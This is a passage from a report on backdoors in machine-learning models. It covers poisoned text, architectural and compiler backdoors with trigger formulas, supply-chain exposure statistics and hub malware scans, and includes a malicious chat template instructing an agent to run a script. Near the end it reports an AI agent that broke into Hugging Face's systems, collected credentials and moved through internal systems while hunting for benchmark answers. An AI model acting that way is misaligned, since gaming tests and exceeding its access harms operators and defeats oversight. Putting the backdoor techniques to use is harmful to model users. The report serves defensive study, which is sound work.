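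The proofs of undetectability still do not apply to a model backdoored through poisoned text. Someone who only writes documents cannot draw the weights from a doctored distribution or edit them after training, and Hu and colleagues do not prove that their backdoor is hard to find. The claim is therefore still correct about the theorems, but poisoned text undermines its practical reassurance.

The attack with a 92.7% success rate used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, but only with the rare string. The trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and results vary a lot between runs. At the full amount, the trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts in the run they used for this comparison, but the average across all three runs was 10.5%.

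It is also unclear how the attack scales to the largest models. Poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 50 million documents of the same length, more than most outsiders could place. Earlier research on simpler backdoors found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples as the training data grow. If that holds here, half a million documents or fewer might be enough for a much larger model, especially since success rose with model size in every setting Hu and colleagues tested.

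Filtering the text is difficult because the most effective documents look like ordinary technical writing. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does. The agent still has to issue the command however well the trigger blends in, so the developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict its permissions or require a person to approve risky commands.

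## Experiments on backdoors in the network's architecture

An organisation with clean data can discard a supplier's weights and train new ones from scratch, which removes any backdoor stored in the old weights. But it will often keep the network's design, which is usually a file of code that somebody else wrote. An attacker who changes only this file can plant an architectural backdoor, which is built into the structure of the network's computation rather than its learned weights.

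These attacks use ordinary building blocks such as sums, averages and maxima, so tools that block malicious code in model files would not stop them.

### A path without weights

Mikel Bober-Irizar and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. A typical classifier passes a picture through convolutional layers, which detect shapes, then a pooling step, which shrinks the data to a fixed size, and then a few final layers, which choose a category. The attacker adds a second connection, with a trigger detector on it, that carries the original picture straight to the pooling step.

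The trigger is a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels. Let *x* be the brightness of a pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white. For each patch of nine pixels, the detector computes

*A* = mean[(e^*x* − 1)¹⁰] × mean[(e^(−*x*) − 1)¹⁰]

The exponent of 10 comes from a simpler version in the same paper. The left factor is large only if the patch contains white pixels, and the right factor only if it contains black ones. A checkerboard of five white and four black pixels gives an *A* of about 12,400. A plain white or plain black patch gives about 2.3, and a mid-grey one gives almost zero. The pooling step adds *A* to the picture's normal features, and the checkerboard's value is large enough to far outweigh them.

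The formula contains no weights, so resetting the weights leaves it in place and training cannot change it. But the layers after it could learn to cancel it out if the detector fired often on the training pictures, so the trigger has to be rare in ordinary data. The detector also has to take the original picture as input, because the attacker cannot predict how newly trained layers will represent the trigger.

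### Retraining from scratch

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their attack with BadNets, which poisons the training data, and with "handcrafted" backdoors, which an attacker makes by editing the weights of a trained network. They first tested all three on CIFAR-10 without any retraining. The attacker trained 50 models for each attack and kept the best:

| Attack | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
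|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

A score of 10% is no better than guessing. The architectural backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points, slightly more than BadNets did. This may be because a sharp edge between pure black and pure white also triggers the detector.

For the main experiment, the attacker planted each kind of backdoor in VGG-11, a standard image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. The defender then reset every weight and trained the network on IMDB-Wiki, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognise 12 people. The researchers repeated the training 50 times for each attack. Afterwards, the trigger affected the BadNets and handcrafted models no more than a model that had never had a backdoor. In the architectural model, it cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level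 of guessing. (The paper also gives the drop as tenfold in one place.)

In the published example, the trigger made the network label every face as Will Smith. The attacker had not chosen him, because the oversized signal pushes all pictures towards one category that depends on how the retraining happens to turn out. The backdoored network was also somewhat worse at recognizing faces in clean photographs. It still named Jim Parsons correctly in one picture, but with 37% confidence, compared with 91% for the network without a backdoor.

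This attack is crude, and the networks and images were small. But the trained network had a working backdoor even though the defender controlled the data, the starting weights and the whole training run.

### Exact triggers and chosen answers

An attacker can choose the category the network predicts by connecting the trigger detector to a single output. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this in VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the chosen category every time after retraining from scratch. They focused on the simpler backdoor, which doesn't let the attacker choose the category, because an unusual output layer is easier to notice.

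Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, made the detector exact. They built it from logic gates, which take inputs of 0 or 1. One gate, called NAND, needs only three ordinary operations:

NAND(*a*, *b*) = sign((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*))

A NAND gate outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Combinations of NAND gates can test for any pattern of zeros and ones, so an attacker can use any trigger that such a pattern can describe.

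One of their examples is also guaranteed to override the output when the trigger is present. Suppose the bank's network ends with one score for "approve" and one for "refuse", and the higher score wins. The altered design subtracts the higher score from both, which does not change the ranking. If the trigger is present, it then adds 1 − *m* to the "approve" score, where *m* is the lower score after the subtraction. Scores of 2 for "approve" and 5 for "refuse" become −3 and 0, and the trigger raises the −3 to 1, so the bank approves the loan. This works for any scores, and therefore for any weights, because no score is above 0 after the subtraction and the addition always raises the "approve" score to at least 1.

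Langford and colleagues sorted architectural backdoors into 12 types by whether the trigger detector uses stored constants or only operators such as pooling, how its signal travels through the network, and whether the attacker chooses the answer. On CIFAR-10, all 12 worked every time and none reduced accuracy. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%, and the other made it more than 100 times slower. Ten required 22 or fewer extra lines of code.

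When the researchers trained networks with and without these backdoors from the same random numbers, the final weights were identical bit for bit. Inspecting the weights would therefore not reveal a backdoor, and neither would replaying the training, because the replay would use the same altered design.

The signature check by Goldwasser and colleagues works alongside any classifier, including one that the bank trained itself, and an attacker could in principle build it into the architecture from fixed gates. The bank could then train the network honestly on its own data and still have a backdoor. By their proof, no efficient test could find it by querying the model, though the bank might find it by reading the design.

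### Language and image models

In 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, brought the attack to transformers that handle both text and pictures. Their trigger is a single token. Software represents each token by a whole number, so the altered design compares every token's number *z* with the trigger's number τ:

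*T* = max σ(100 × (0.5 − |*z* − τ|))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A match gives σ(50), almost exactly 1, while any other token gives at most σ(−50), almost exactly 0. One layer then adds *T* × *s* to the model's internal representation, where *s* is a stored vector that steers the model towards the attacker's goal. To make a model refuse harmless questions, the attacker computed *s* from the average difference between 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 that it answered.

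With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL-8B refused every test question and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused at least 98.7%. Other steering vectors made both models judge harmful pictures harmless every time. For the image generator FLUX-1, the attacker replaced the "o" in "of" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same, which raised the share of pictures containing nudity from 0.8% to 90.5% for one set of ordinary captions.

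Retraining from scratch would probably weaken this attack. The token detector would remain, but *s* is a direction in the original model's representation and would have no particular meaning in a newly trained one. The experiments kept the pretrained weights. Few users retrain models of this size, so this weakness limits the attack less than it would for a small classifier.

Servers often process requests from several users together in a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes architectural backdoors that let an attacker read or control the answers to other users' requests in the same batch.

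### Compilers and automated design

A bank that designs its own network still has to compile the trained model. In the ImpNet attack by Clifford and colleagues, a malicious compiler adds a trigger detector during compilation. Retraining does not get rid of the detector, because the compiler adds it again each time. The attack always worked and had no effect on clean inputs.

The text trigger is the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". With gaps of up to nine tokens there are 9⁷ patterns, or about 4.8 million, and the chosen one did not occur in Wikipedia. A defender who knew the scheme could try every pattern. The picture trigger, a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour channels, has 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to search.

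Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. Compilers merge and reorder calculations to save time, which changes how the results are rounded. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found tiny differences between original and compiled models in every case they measured, though none changed a prediction on their test inputs. They then built models that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance and four detectors did not flag the model. After compilation with unmodified software, the trigger worked every time. The attacker has to prepare the weights, so retraining from scratch should remove this backdoor. A user who keeps the weights should test the compiled model as well as the original.

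Chen and colleagues also found natural triggers, which nobody had planted, in 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face. They searched for inputs whose top two scores are so close that rounding determines which is higher.

Attackers can also tamper with automated design tools, which try many network designs and keep the ones that score best. Bober-Irizar and colleagues altered one to favour designs that fail when a trigger is present, but the effect was too small to matter, and further training removed it within a few passes through the data. They attribute the weak result to the narrow range of designs the tool could consider. A later attack, presented in *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022), was more successful, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025). It changes the search so that the winning design contains a shortcut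 that a trigger can exploit even after the network is trained on clean data.

### Whether people notice

Langford and colleagues asked 11 people from a university computer science department, nearly all of them undergraduates or doctoral students, to look for backdoors in model code. Participants had two minutes per design and knew that it might contain a backdoor. They identified the backdoor in about 37% of the 30 cases with one, often with little confidence, and suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 clean designs. The researchers call the results anecdotal.

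Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study with 14 practitioners, including three from industry. Each received a clean and an altered version of two designs and had 15 minutes to choose the versions they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the altered version of both designs. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors.

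These studies show that a quick read is unreliable, but a proper audit would take longer and use better tools. In the later study, the attacker's additions made up 1% to 1.5% of each file, so a line-by-line comparison of the two versions should have narrowed the search considerably. Langford and colleagues also tried two chatbots in January 2024. Bard found about half of the backdoors and GPT-3.5 found almost none, but current models are far more capable and might do much better.

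### Reading, comparing and rebuilding the design

Defenders can read a network's structure, an advantage they lack with its weights. Langford and colleagues point out that a detector needs data the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights, such as the raw input, the final output or the output of a frozen layer. An auditor can therefore trace where each of these few sources leads. In the bank's classifier, a connection that carries the application's fields past all the trained layers would need an explanation.

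Finding a backdoor by inspecting the architecture is harder in large networks, because honest designs also contain many branches and shortcuts. The harmless object detector YOLOv5, for example, has a section that looks much like a backdoor. Some drawing tools display only components with weights, so they would leave out most of these attacks. A list of forbidden gates would not help much either, since there are at least 1,067 exact ways to build NAND from four operations. A stricter rule that bans all chains of fixed functions except approved ones is more promising.

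Comparing a network with a reference design works well if the user has a trustworthy reference in the same form. But published versions of the same network often differ for innocent reasons, and compilation changes the structure further. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a compiler turns ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1 into 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two are equivalent apart from rounding, but comparing their operations would show a difference.

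The user can also rebuild the network from a published specification or use the official code. This removes any backdoor in the supplier's design file, even an undetected one, but not a backdoor in the weights. It can work without retraining. Langford and colleagues loaded ordinary weights into altered designs with no loss of accuracy, so a user should also be able to load a supplier's weights into a clean design. Rebuilding isn't possible when the supplier's code is the only description of the network, as it may be for a new custom model. Automatically generated networks pose a similar problem, because their connections are so irregular and their numbers so unexplained that an auditor can't tell what belongs there.

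| Where the attack takes place | After retraining from scratch | What exposes or removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Design file (Langford and colleagues) | Still works | Reading the code; a trusted design |
| Design file with a stored vector (Briglia and colleagues) | Probably much weaker; untested | The same |
| Malicious compiler (Clifford and colleagues) | Returns at the next compilation | A trusted compiler |
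| Honest compiler, prepared weights (Chen and colleagues) | Should disappear | New weights |
| Automated design (*Neural Architectural Backdoors*) | Still works, according to the survey | A design from another source |

A user who can't read or replace the network's design can try to change which input triggers the backdoor. Langford and colleagues did this by adding a small trainable layer before the network and another after it. The backdoor is still there, but the attacker no longer knows which input will activate it. In their tests, the added layers disrupted the attacks with little loss of accuracy.

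Another option is to monitor the model as it runs. Briglia and colleagues measure how much the internal representation changes from layer to layer and flag unusual inputs. On Qwen3-VL, their method caught all 500 triggered questions but also flagged 2.6% of ordinary ones. At that rate, if one question in 10,000 contained the trigger, there would be about 260 false alarms for each true one.

A malicious compiler leaves the source code and the trained model clean, so the user would have to find the backdoor in the compiled file. When Clifford and colleagues examined an infected language model, the attack had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. They could recognise it because they knew what to look for and the added functions had revealing names, which an attacker could remove. They advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that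 nobody can verify. Building a compiler from audited source code is safer, but the build itself requires a compiler, and Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compromised compiler can insert a backdoor even when the source code is clean.

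## Surveys and counts of how much control organisations give up

Nearly every attack above requires the victim to let somebody else control the weights, the random numbers, the design file or the training text. Dawson, Umer and Polikar called outsourced training rare but gave no figures. The available evidence comes from a survey of practitioners, official business statistics and download counts.

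### A survey of 271 practitioners

For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups for machine-learning engineers, and did not pay them. They did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT.

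The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions about the respondent, one of their AI projects, and security. Some covered where the project's models and data came from, and whether outsiders could see the training data, submit inputs to the model, read its outputs or obtain its weights.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| We fine-tune models from third parties | 48.1% |
| We use no third-party models | 24.3% |
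| Outsiders cannot access our training data | 71.6% |
| Our training data is publicly accessible | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can access our training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| We use open-source code | 88.8% |

The results on data access support the view that researchers exaggerate the threat. Only 4.7% of respondents, about 13 people, gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, both of which a data-poisoning attack needs. Grosse and colleagues compared this with 32 published backdoor attacks, 20 of which assumed an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data.

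The results on models support the other side. Almost half of the respondents start from weights that somebody else trained, and whoever trained them had no need to reach the respondent's data. A bank can keep its loan records strictly private and still fine-tune a checkpoint whose history it doesn't know. In this sample, direct access to the data was rare and inherited weights were common, which argues against Dawson and colleagues' focus on people who contribute poisoned data. (Downloading a checkpoint is not the same as commissioning one, but the uploader has just as much control over the weights.)

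The other 27.6% gave a different answer about third-party models or did not answer, so the share who use such models in some way is between 48.1% and 75.7%.

At most 11.2% of respondents could have had complete control, using neither third-party models nor open-source code, because 88.8% used open-source code. Using that code can expose a company to attacks that arrive in a software library, such as doctored random numbers or an altered network design. A company can read open-source code before using it, but the survey does not show how many do.

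Training data that is closed to outsiders can still come from public sources. Among respondents with closed training data, only 47.1% used no data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from them. Someone who poisons a public source can therefore reach the companies that use it without access to their files.

Inexperience does not seem to explain why organisations rely on other people's models. Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the use of pretrained models and company size, team size or the respondent's knowledge of AI or security. Because they ran 56 such tests, they used a strict threshold and could have missed weak links.

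The survey has serious limits. Seventy respondents left questions unanswered, and 77.1% worked for companies with headquarters in North America or Europe. Only 4.8% worked in finance and insurance, so the results are weak evidence about banks. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that figure would apply only to a random sample, and these respondents chose to take part. The researchers also point out that respondents could only report the kinds of access they knew about, so real exposure may be higher.

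The survey is also more than three years old. In 2023, a company usually knew whether it let outsiders submit inputs to its model. An agent today may read web pages and code comments that anyone can write, so a company can expose its model to triggers without offering the model to the public.

### Official statistics

National statistical offices in the EU ask firms how they obtain AI. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports a 2021 survey of 148,000 enterprises with at least ten employees. Among the 8% that used AI, 53% bought ready-made commercial systems, 38% used systems that an outside provider had developed or modified, and 22% had their own staff modify open-source software. These groups overlap because a firm may use several systems.

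Large firms used outside providers more often than small ones (53% compared with 34%), even though they can more easily afford their own experts. The information and communication sector was the main exception to the reliance on suppliers, with 55% of its AI users developing their own systems.

These figures suggest that outside development is not rare, but Eurostat counts software and systems, not trained weights. An outside provider might train a model from scratch, fine-tune one, or just connect a finished product to the firm's database. The 38% is therefore closer to an upper limit on commissioned training than an estimate of it. There seems to be no official figure for the share of organisations that train on rented cloud machines or pay for a fine-tuning service.

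The 2021 figures also describe a much smaller group of users. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, the share of EU firms that use AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. If the number of firms stayed about the same, at least three in five of the 2025 users were not using AI in 2021.

Firms' uses of AI have also changed. In 2021, 1% of firms used AI to generate language, while in 2025 about 9% used it to generate text, speech or code. Few of these firms can have trained a language model themselves, so reliance on suppliers has probably grown. Manufacturers that use AI also seem to rely mostly on suppliers. In 2024, around 6% of manufacturers used off-the-shelf AI and under 2% developed their own, according to Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, which draws on Eurostat data.

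Many firms never receive the weights of the models they use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that closed models, which customers can use only through the supplier's service, account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The proof about hidden signature checks matters most for these customers. However, most of that revenue probably goes to large companies with a lot to lose from a scandal.

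### A few popular models and a great many copies

The Hugging Face hub held 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to theCUBE Research. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, reports that 85.6% of these repositories have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories.

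Longpre and colleagues had access to the hub's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted each user at most once a day for each model. They listed the 200 most downloaded models of every week. Over the whole period, 2,875 different models made the list, and these accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (A report by Hugging Face (2026) gives the same percentage for the top 200 models alone, apparently by mistaking the length of the weekly list for the number of models.)

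Downloads are also concentrated among a few publishers. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* found that 50 people and organisations accounted for 80.22% of downloads. In a 2026 snapshot of the hub, *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 2.24% of models were linked to any public application hosted there, and a tenth of those models had 79.8% of the links.

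A typical user therefore downloads a popular file, and one bad upload among millions may never reach anyone. But an attacker who altered a popular file would reach a very large number of users.

Many of the less popular models are derivatives, made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise adapting an existing model. Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common starting point. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, with Google's models second at 82,506. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen.

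The total depends on what counts as a derivative. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted about 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with the name Qwen. Records of which model each upload was derived from also rely on the uploader's description, which can leave out the base model or name a respected one that the file does not come from.

### Who makes the copies

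Longpre and colleagues found that models published by companies accounted for about 70% of downloads before 2022 and 37% in 2025. Over the same period, the share for individual users with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%. Bingsu, an individual account, has 5.3% of all-time downloads made within a year of a model's release, more than Facebook's 4.6%.

Some unaffiliated users are established researchers or developers whose work thousands of people have checked, so the 39% is an upper limit for uploaders who are impossible to identify. The true share could be far lower, but nobody seems to have counted these uploaders.

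Another group of publishers repackages other people's models, for instance by compressing them to run on an ordinary computer. Three of these publishers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. According to The AI Wire, the hub had 28,531 copies of Qwen models converted to GGUF, a format popular for running models locally, and Qwen had published 54 of them.

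A bank that trusts Alibaba but downloads one of the other 28,477 also has to trust whoever converted it. Conversion changes the stored numbers, so the bank cannot verify the download by checking that it matches the original file. The bank could convert the original itself, which takes far less computation than training, or repeat the uploader's conversion with the same tool and settings and compare the results.

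Derivative models also tend to come with less information about their history. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models and found that a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have documentation that includes a phrase such as "automatically generated".

The original models have also become less open. Longpre and colleagues report that models with published training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025. Without the data, outsiders cannot repeat the training or search it for poisoned examples.

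### How one altered model would spread

Suppose an attacker gains control of a popular publisher's account and replaces a base model with a backdoored version. What happens next depends on how people build on it:

- A fine-tuned model made from the new file starts with the backdoor, though the extra training may weaken it.
- A compressed copy also starts with it, unless the rounding happens to break it.
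- An adapter's users download the base model separately, so even an adapter that someone trained on the clean version will run on the backdoored one if they fetch the base after the switch.

Existing fine-tuned and compressed copies stay clean because they contain their own weights. A user who records a fingerprint of the original file and rejects any other version is also safe from the switch, but not from a backdoor already in the file when they downloaded it.

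The Qwen figures give a rough idea of how fast a backdoor could spread. Constellation Research quotes 180 to 210 new derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, or 5,400 to 6,300 in 30 days. The family has more than 460 models, though, and an attacker might alter only one. If people built on all of them equally, the altered model would gain about 12 to 14 derivatives in 30 days. A popular model would gain many more, but people who had already saved a clean copy would not pass on the backdoor.

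An attacker can plant a backdoor in a derivative of a model instead of the original. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those eighteen. Someone who had altered those two before others built on them could have passed a backdoor to as many as 128 models while IBM's file remained clean. Most of the other direct derivatives were compressed copies, and altering one of those would have affected only the people who downloaded it.

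Removing the backdoor would take longer than spreading it. The publisher could restore the original file within minutes, but the derivatives would remain in other people's accounts and on private machines. Anyone trying to find them would have to rely on the same incomplete family tree and know which version of the base model each person had used.

### From exposure to risk

A download does not show that anyone relies on the model. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, explains that the hub counts requests for certain files, including requests that retrieve only information about a file. Automated software makes many of these requests. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that routine tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that few people use.

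Download counts can also understate use. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICKLEBALL* that some companies reach model hubs through an internal mirror. One download to a mirror can serve a whole workforce.

The surveys and counts show that many organisations cannot use control over their own training as a defence, so they have to rely on their suppliers' good faith or on detecting attacks. Even perfect figures on use would measure only reliance on suppliers, which is not evidence that any supplier is hostile.

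The risk to these organisations depends mainly on how many of the models they choose contain a backdoor, which none of these sources measures. Suppose that 48.1% of a million organisations each build on one third-party model. If one in 100 of those models had a backdoor, about 4,800 organisations would be affected. If the rate were one in a million, there would probably be none. Raising the share of organisations to 75.7%, the highest figure consistent with the survey, would increase the expected number affected by a little over half, while the difference between the two backdoor rates changes it by a factor of 10,000.

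## Scans of model hubs and reports of real attacks

Researchers who scan model hubs keep finding malicious files, and security firms documented several attacks on hub users in 2026. Nearly all of these attacks used embedded malware, which harms the user's computer regardless of what the model's weights have learned. The attacks show that some uploaders are hostile, but they are weak evidence about backdoors in the weights.

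### How a model's files can carry an attack

A repository on a hub can hold weights, settings, a description of the architecture and sometimes program code. The security firm Zafran argues that people treat all of this as passive data, even though some of it can end up running as code (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

The best-known danger is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Kellas and colleagues explain that a pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object. The program normally calls functions that restore the model's weights, but it can call almost any function, so a malicious file can run commands on the user's computer as soon as the user opens it, with the user's access to files and passwords. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

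Other attacks use custom code. Some models have a design that the standard software doesn't include, so the uploader adds Python code to the repository. Hugging Face's software is meant to run this code only if the user switches on a setting called trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the execution of untrusted code.

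Leaving the setting off has not always been enough to block malicious code. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a malicious configuration file run code during an ordinary load. Zafran found three more flaws in Diffusers, a library for image generators with about seven million downloads a month. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so code could get past the check. Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws in May 2026.

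Language models also come with a chat template, a short program that puts the conversation into the format the model expects. A malicious template can add text that the model reads but the user never sees. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found two attackers doing this on Hugging Face. One attacker's template told the model to start every answer with a command, which the user might copy and run. The other attacker's template added a fake system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script, but only if the user's message contained a trigger phrase.

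The template with the trigger phrase is a backdoor in the sense used here, since it makes the model misbehave when a secret condition is met. It is much easier to find than the backdoors in the proofs, because anyone can read the trigger in the template. Replacing the template removes the backdoor.

Finally, an attacker can append a malicious program to a model file. A GGUF file begins with a list of where each block of weights is stored. Software that loads the model reads only those places, so data added after the last block doesn't affect the model. The added program is harmless until something extracts and starts it, such as a command that the user runs.

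Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 project that hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights. This is still embedded malware, because the weights only store it and the attack does not depend on the model's answers.

### Three scans with very different rates

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents a scanner called ModelShield, which runs each model in isolation on made-up input. It records every request to the operating system and works out which ones the model caused. It then compares those requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a file of passwords and sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Reading the file is not enough on its own, because harmless software sometimes opens sensitive files.

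Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August. They also describe MalHug, a scanner from 2024 that looks for suspicious code in model files and dataset scripts without running it.

Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and reported malicious GGUF models. Düzgün's tool looks for harmful templates and hidden data without running anything.

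| Scan | Models or repositories | Judged malicious | Per million | Described as real malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, Hugging Face | more than 705,000 | 91 | about 129 | not given separately |
| ModelShield, three hubs, spring 2026 | 145,000 | 41 | 283 | 2 |
| The same, Hugging Face only | 105,000 | 41 | 390 | 2 |
| ModelShield, Hugging Face, to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 468 | 2 |
| Düzgün, Hugging Face, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |

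The highest rate is about 300 times the lowest, but the scans counted different things. More than half of the 41 models that ModelShield found in spring were plain pickle files or PyTorch files, which also commonly use pickle. Düzgün's five were all GGUF models, but the rate of 1.5 per million is a share of all repositories, including the many without a GGUF file. The hub has at least 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models alone, so the rate among GGUF repositories could be as high as about 175 per million.

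The timing of a scan also affects how many malicious models it finds. ModelShield checked recent uploads, some of which Hugging Face removed soon afterwards. Düzgün counted only malicious models that were still online on one day, so the count left out any that the hub had already deleted.

The biggest difference is probably in what counts as malicious. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware, and many of the rest may be demonstrations or tests by security researchers. Kellas and colleagues' collection of 84 known malicious models, assembled from real and artificial examples, includes 16 that only print some text and another that creates a file called "YOUAREHACKED.txt".

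ModelShield found four samples of real malware among about 329,000 Hugging Face models, or 12 per million. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per million. Some of the four may have been tests, since both of the spring samples came from repositories with "test" in their names. However, one of those two was built to give an outside computer control of the victim's machine, and the other sent information about the machine to outside servers.

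ModelShield found no malicious models on ModelScope or Kaggle. At Hugging Face's overall rate, ModelScope's 30,000 models should have included about 12, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the reason may only be that researchers prefer to upload their tests to Hugging Face. At the rate for real malware in the same spring scan, the expected number on ModelScope was about 0.6, so finding none is little evidence that real malware is rarer there. ModelScope does have hostile users; in autumn 2026 it removed accounts linked to one of the attacks described below.

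### What malware scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploads with an antivirus program, a scanner for suspicious pickle files, and services from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog, according to Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They found no public documentation of comparable scanning on Kaggle, which relies mainly on running models in an isolated environment.

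A hub's scanners can fail to flag a malicious upload. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes one of ModelShield's spring discoveries, a supposed language model with no real weights. The upload stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the hub had either reported no problem or not yet finished.

Ali and Case compared several tools on the 84 known malicious models and 252 harmless ones. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, is a safe loader rather than a scanner. It works out which functions a model legitimately needs and blocks all others.

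| Tool | Malicious models flagged or blocked, out of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

Of the 37 malicious models that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and others failed because they contained errors or needed Windows or software that was not installed. Its detection may therefore be better than the number of misses suggests. A tool that monitors behaviour correctly ignores a model that only prints text, but it will also miss malware that activates only on a particular date, input or operating system.

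Ali and Case also report that the other scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models from the spring scan. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 are the models it had found. In a fairer test on 10,000 models, the other scanners together flagged 565. A manual check confirmed eight of these as malicious, so only 1.4% of the alarms were correct. ModelShield caught five of the eight, so its count of 41 is probably too low.

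Hubs could run ModelShield on every upload. One copy on a modest virtual machine can check about 4,850 models a day, and Hugging Face grew by roughly 2,500 repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026. But uploaders can change their files later, and rechecking the whole hub every week would take almost 100 such machines. ModelShield also skips files larger than 5 GB, including many language models.

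### Four incidents from July to November 2026

In the most serious incident, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems over a weekend in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset, rather than a model, to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems. Investigators reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

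Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent it was, but it turned out to be running on OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI said that the models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agent had administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed private source code. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly notes that the agent had been able to make unauthorised changes, even though the company found none.

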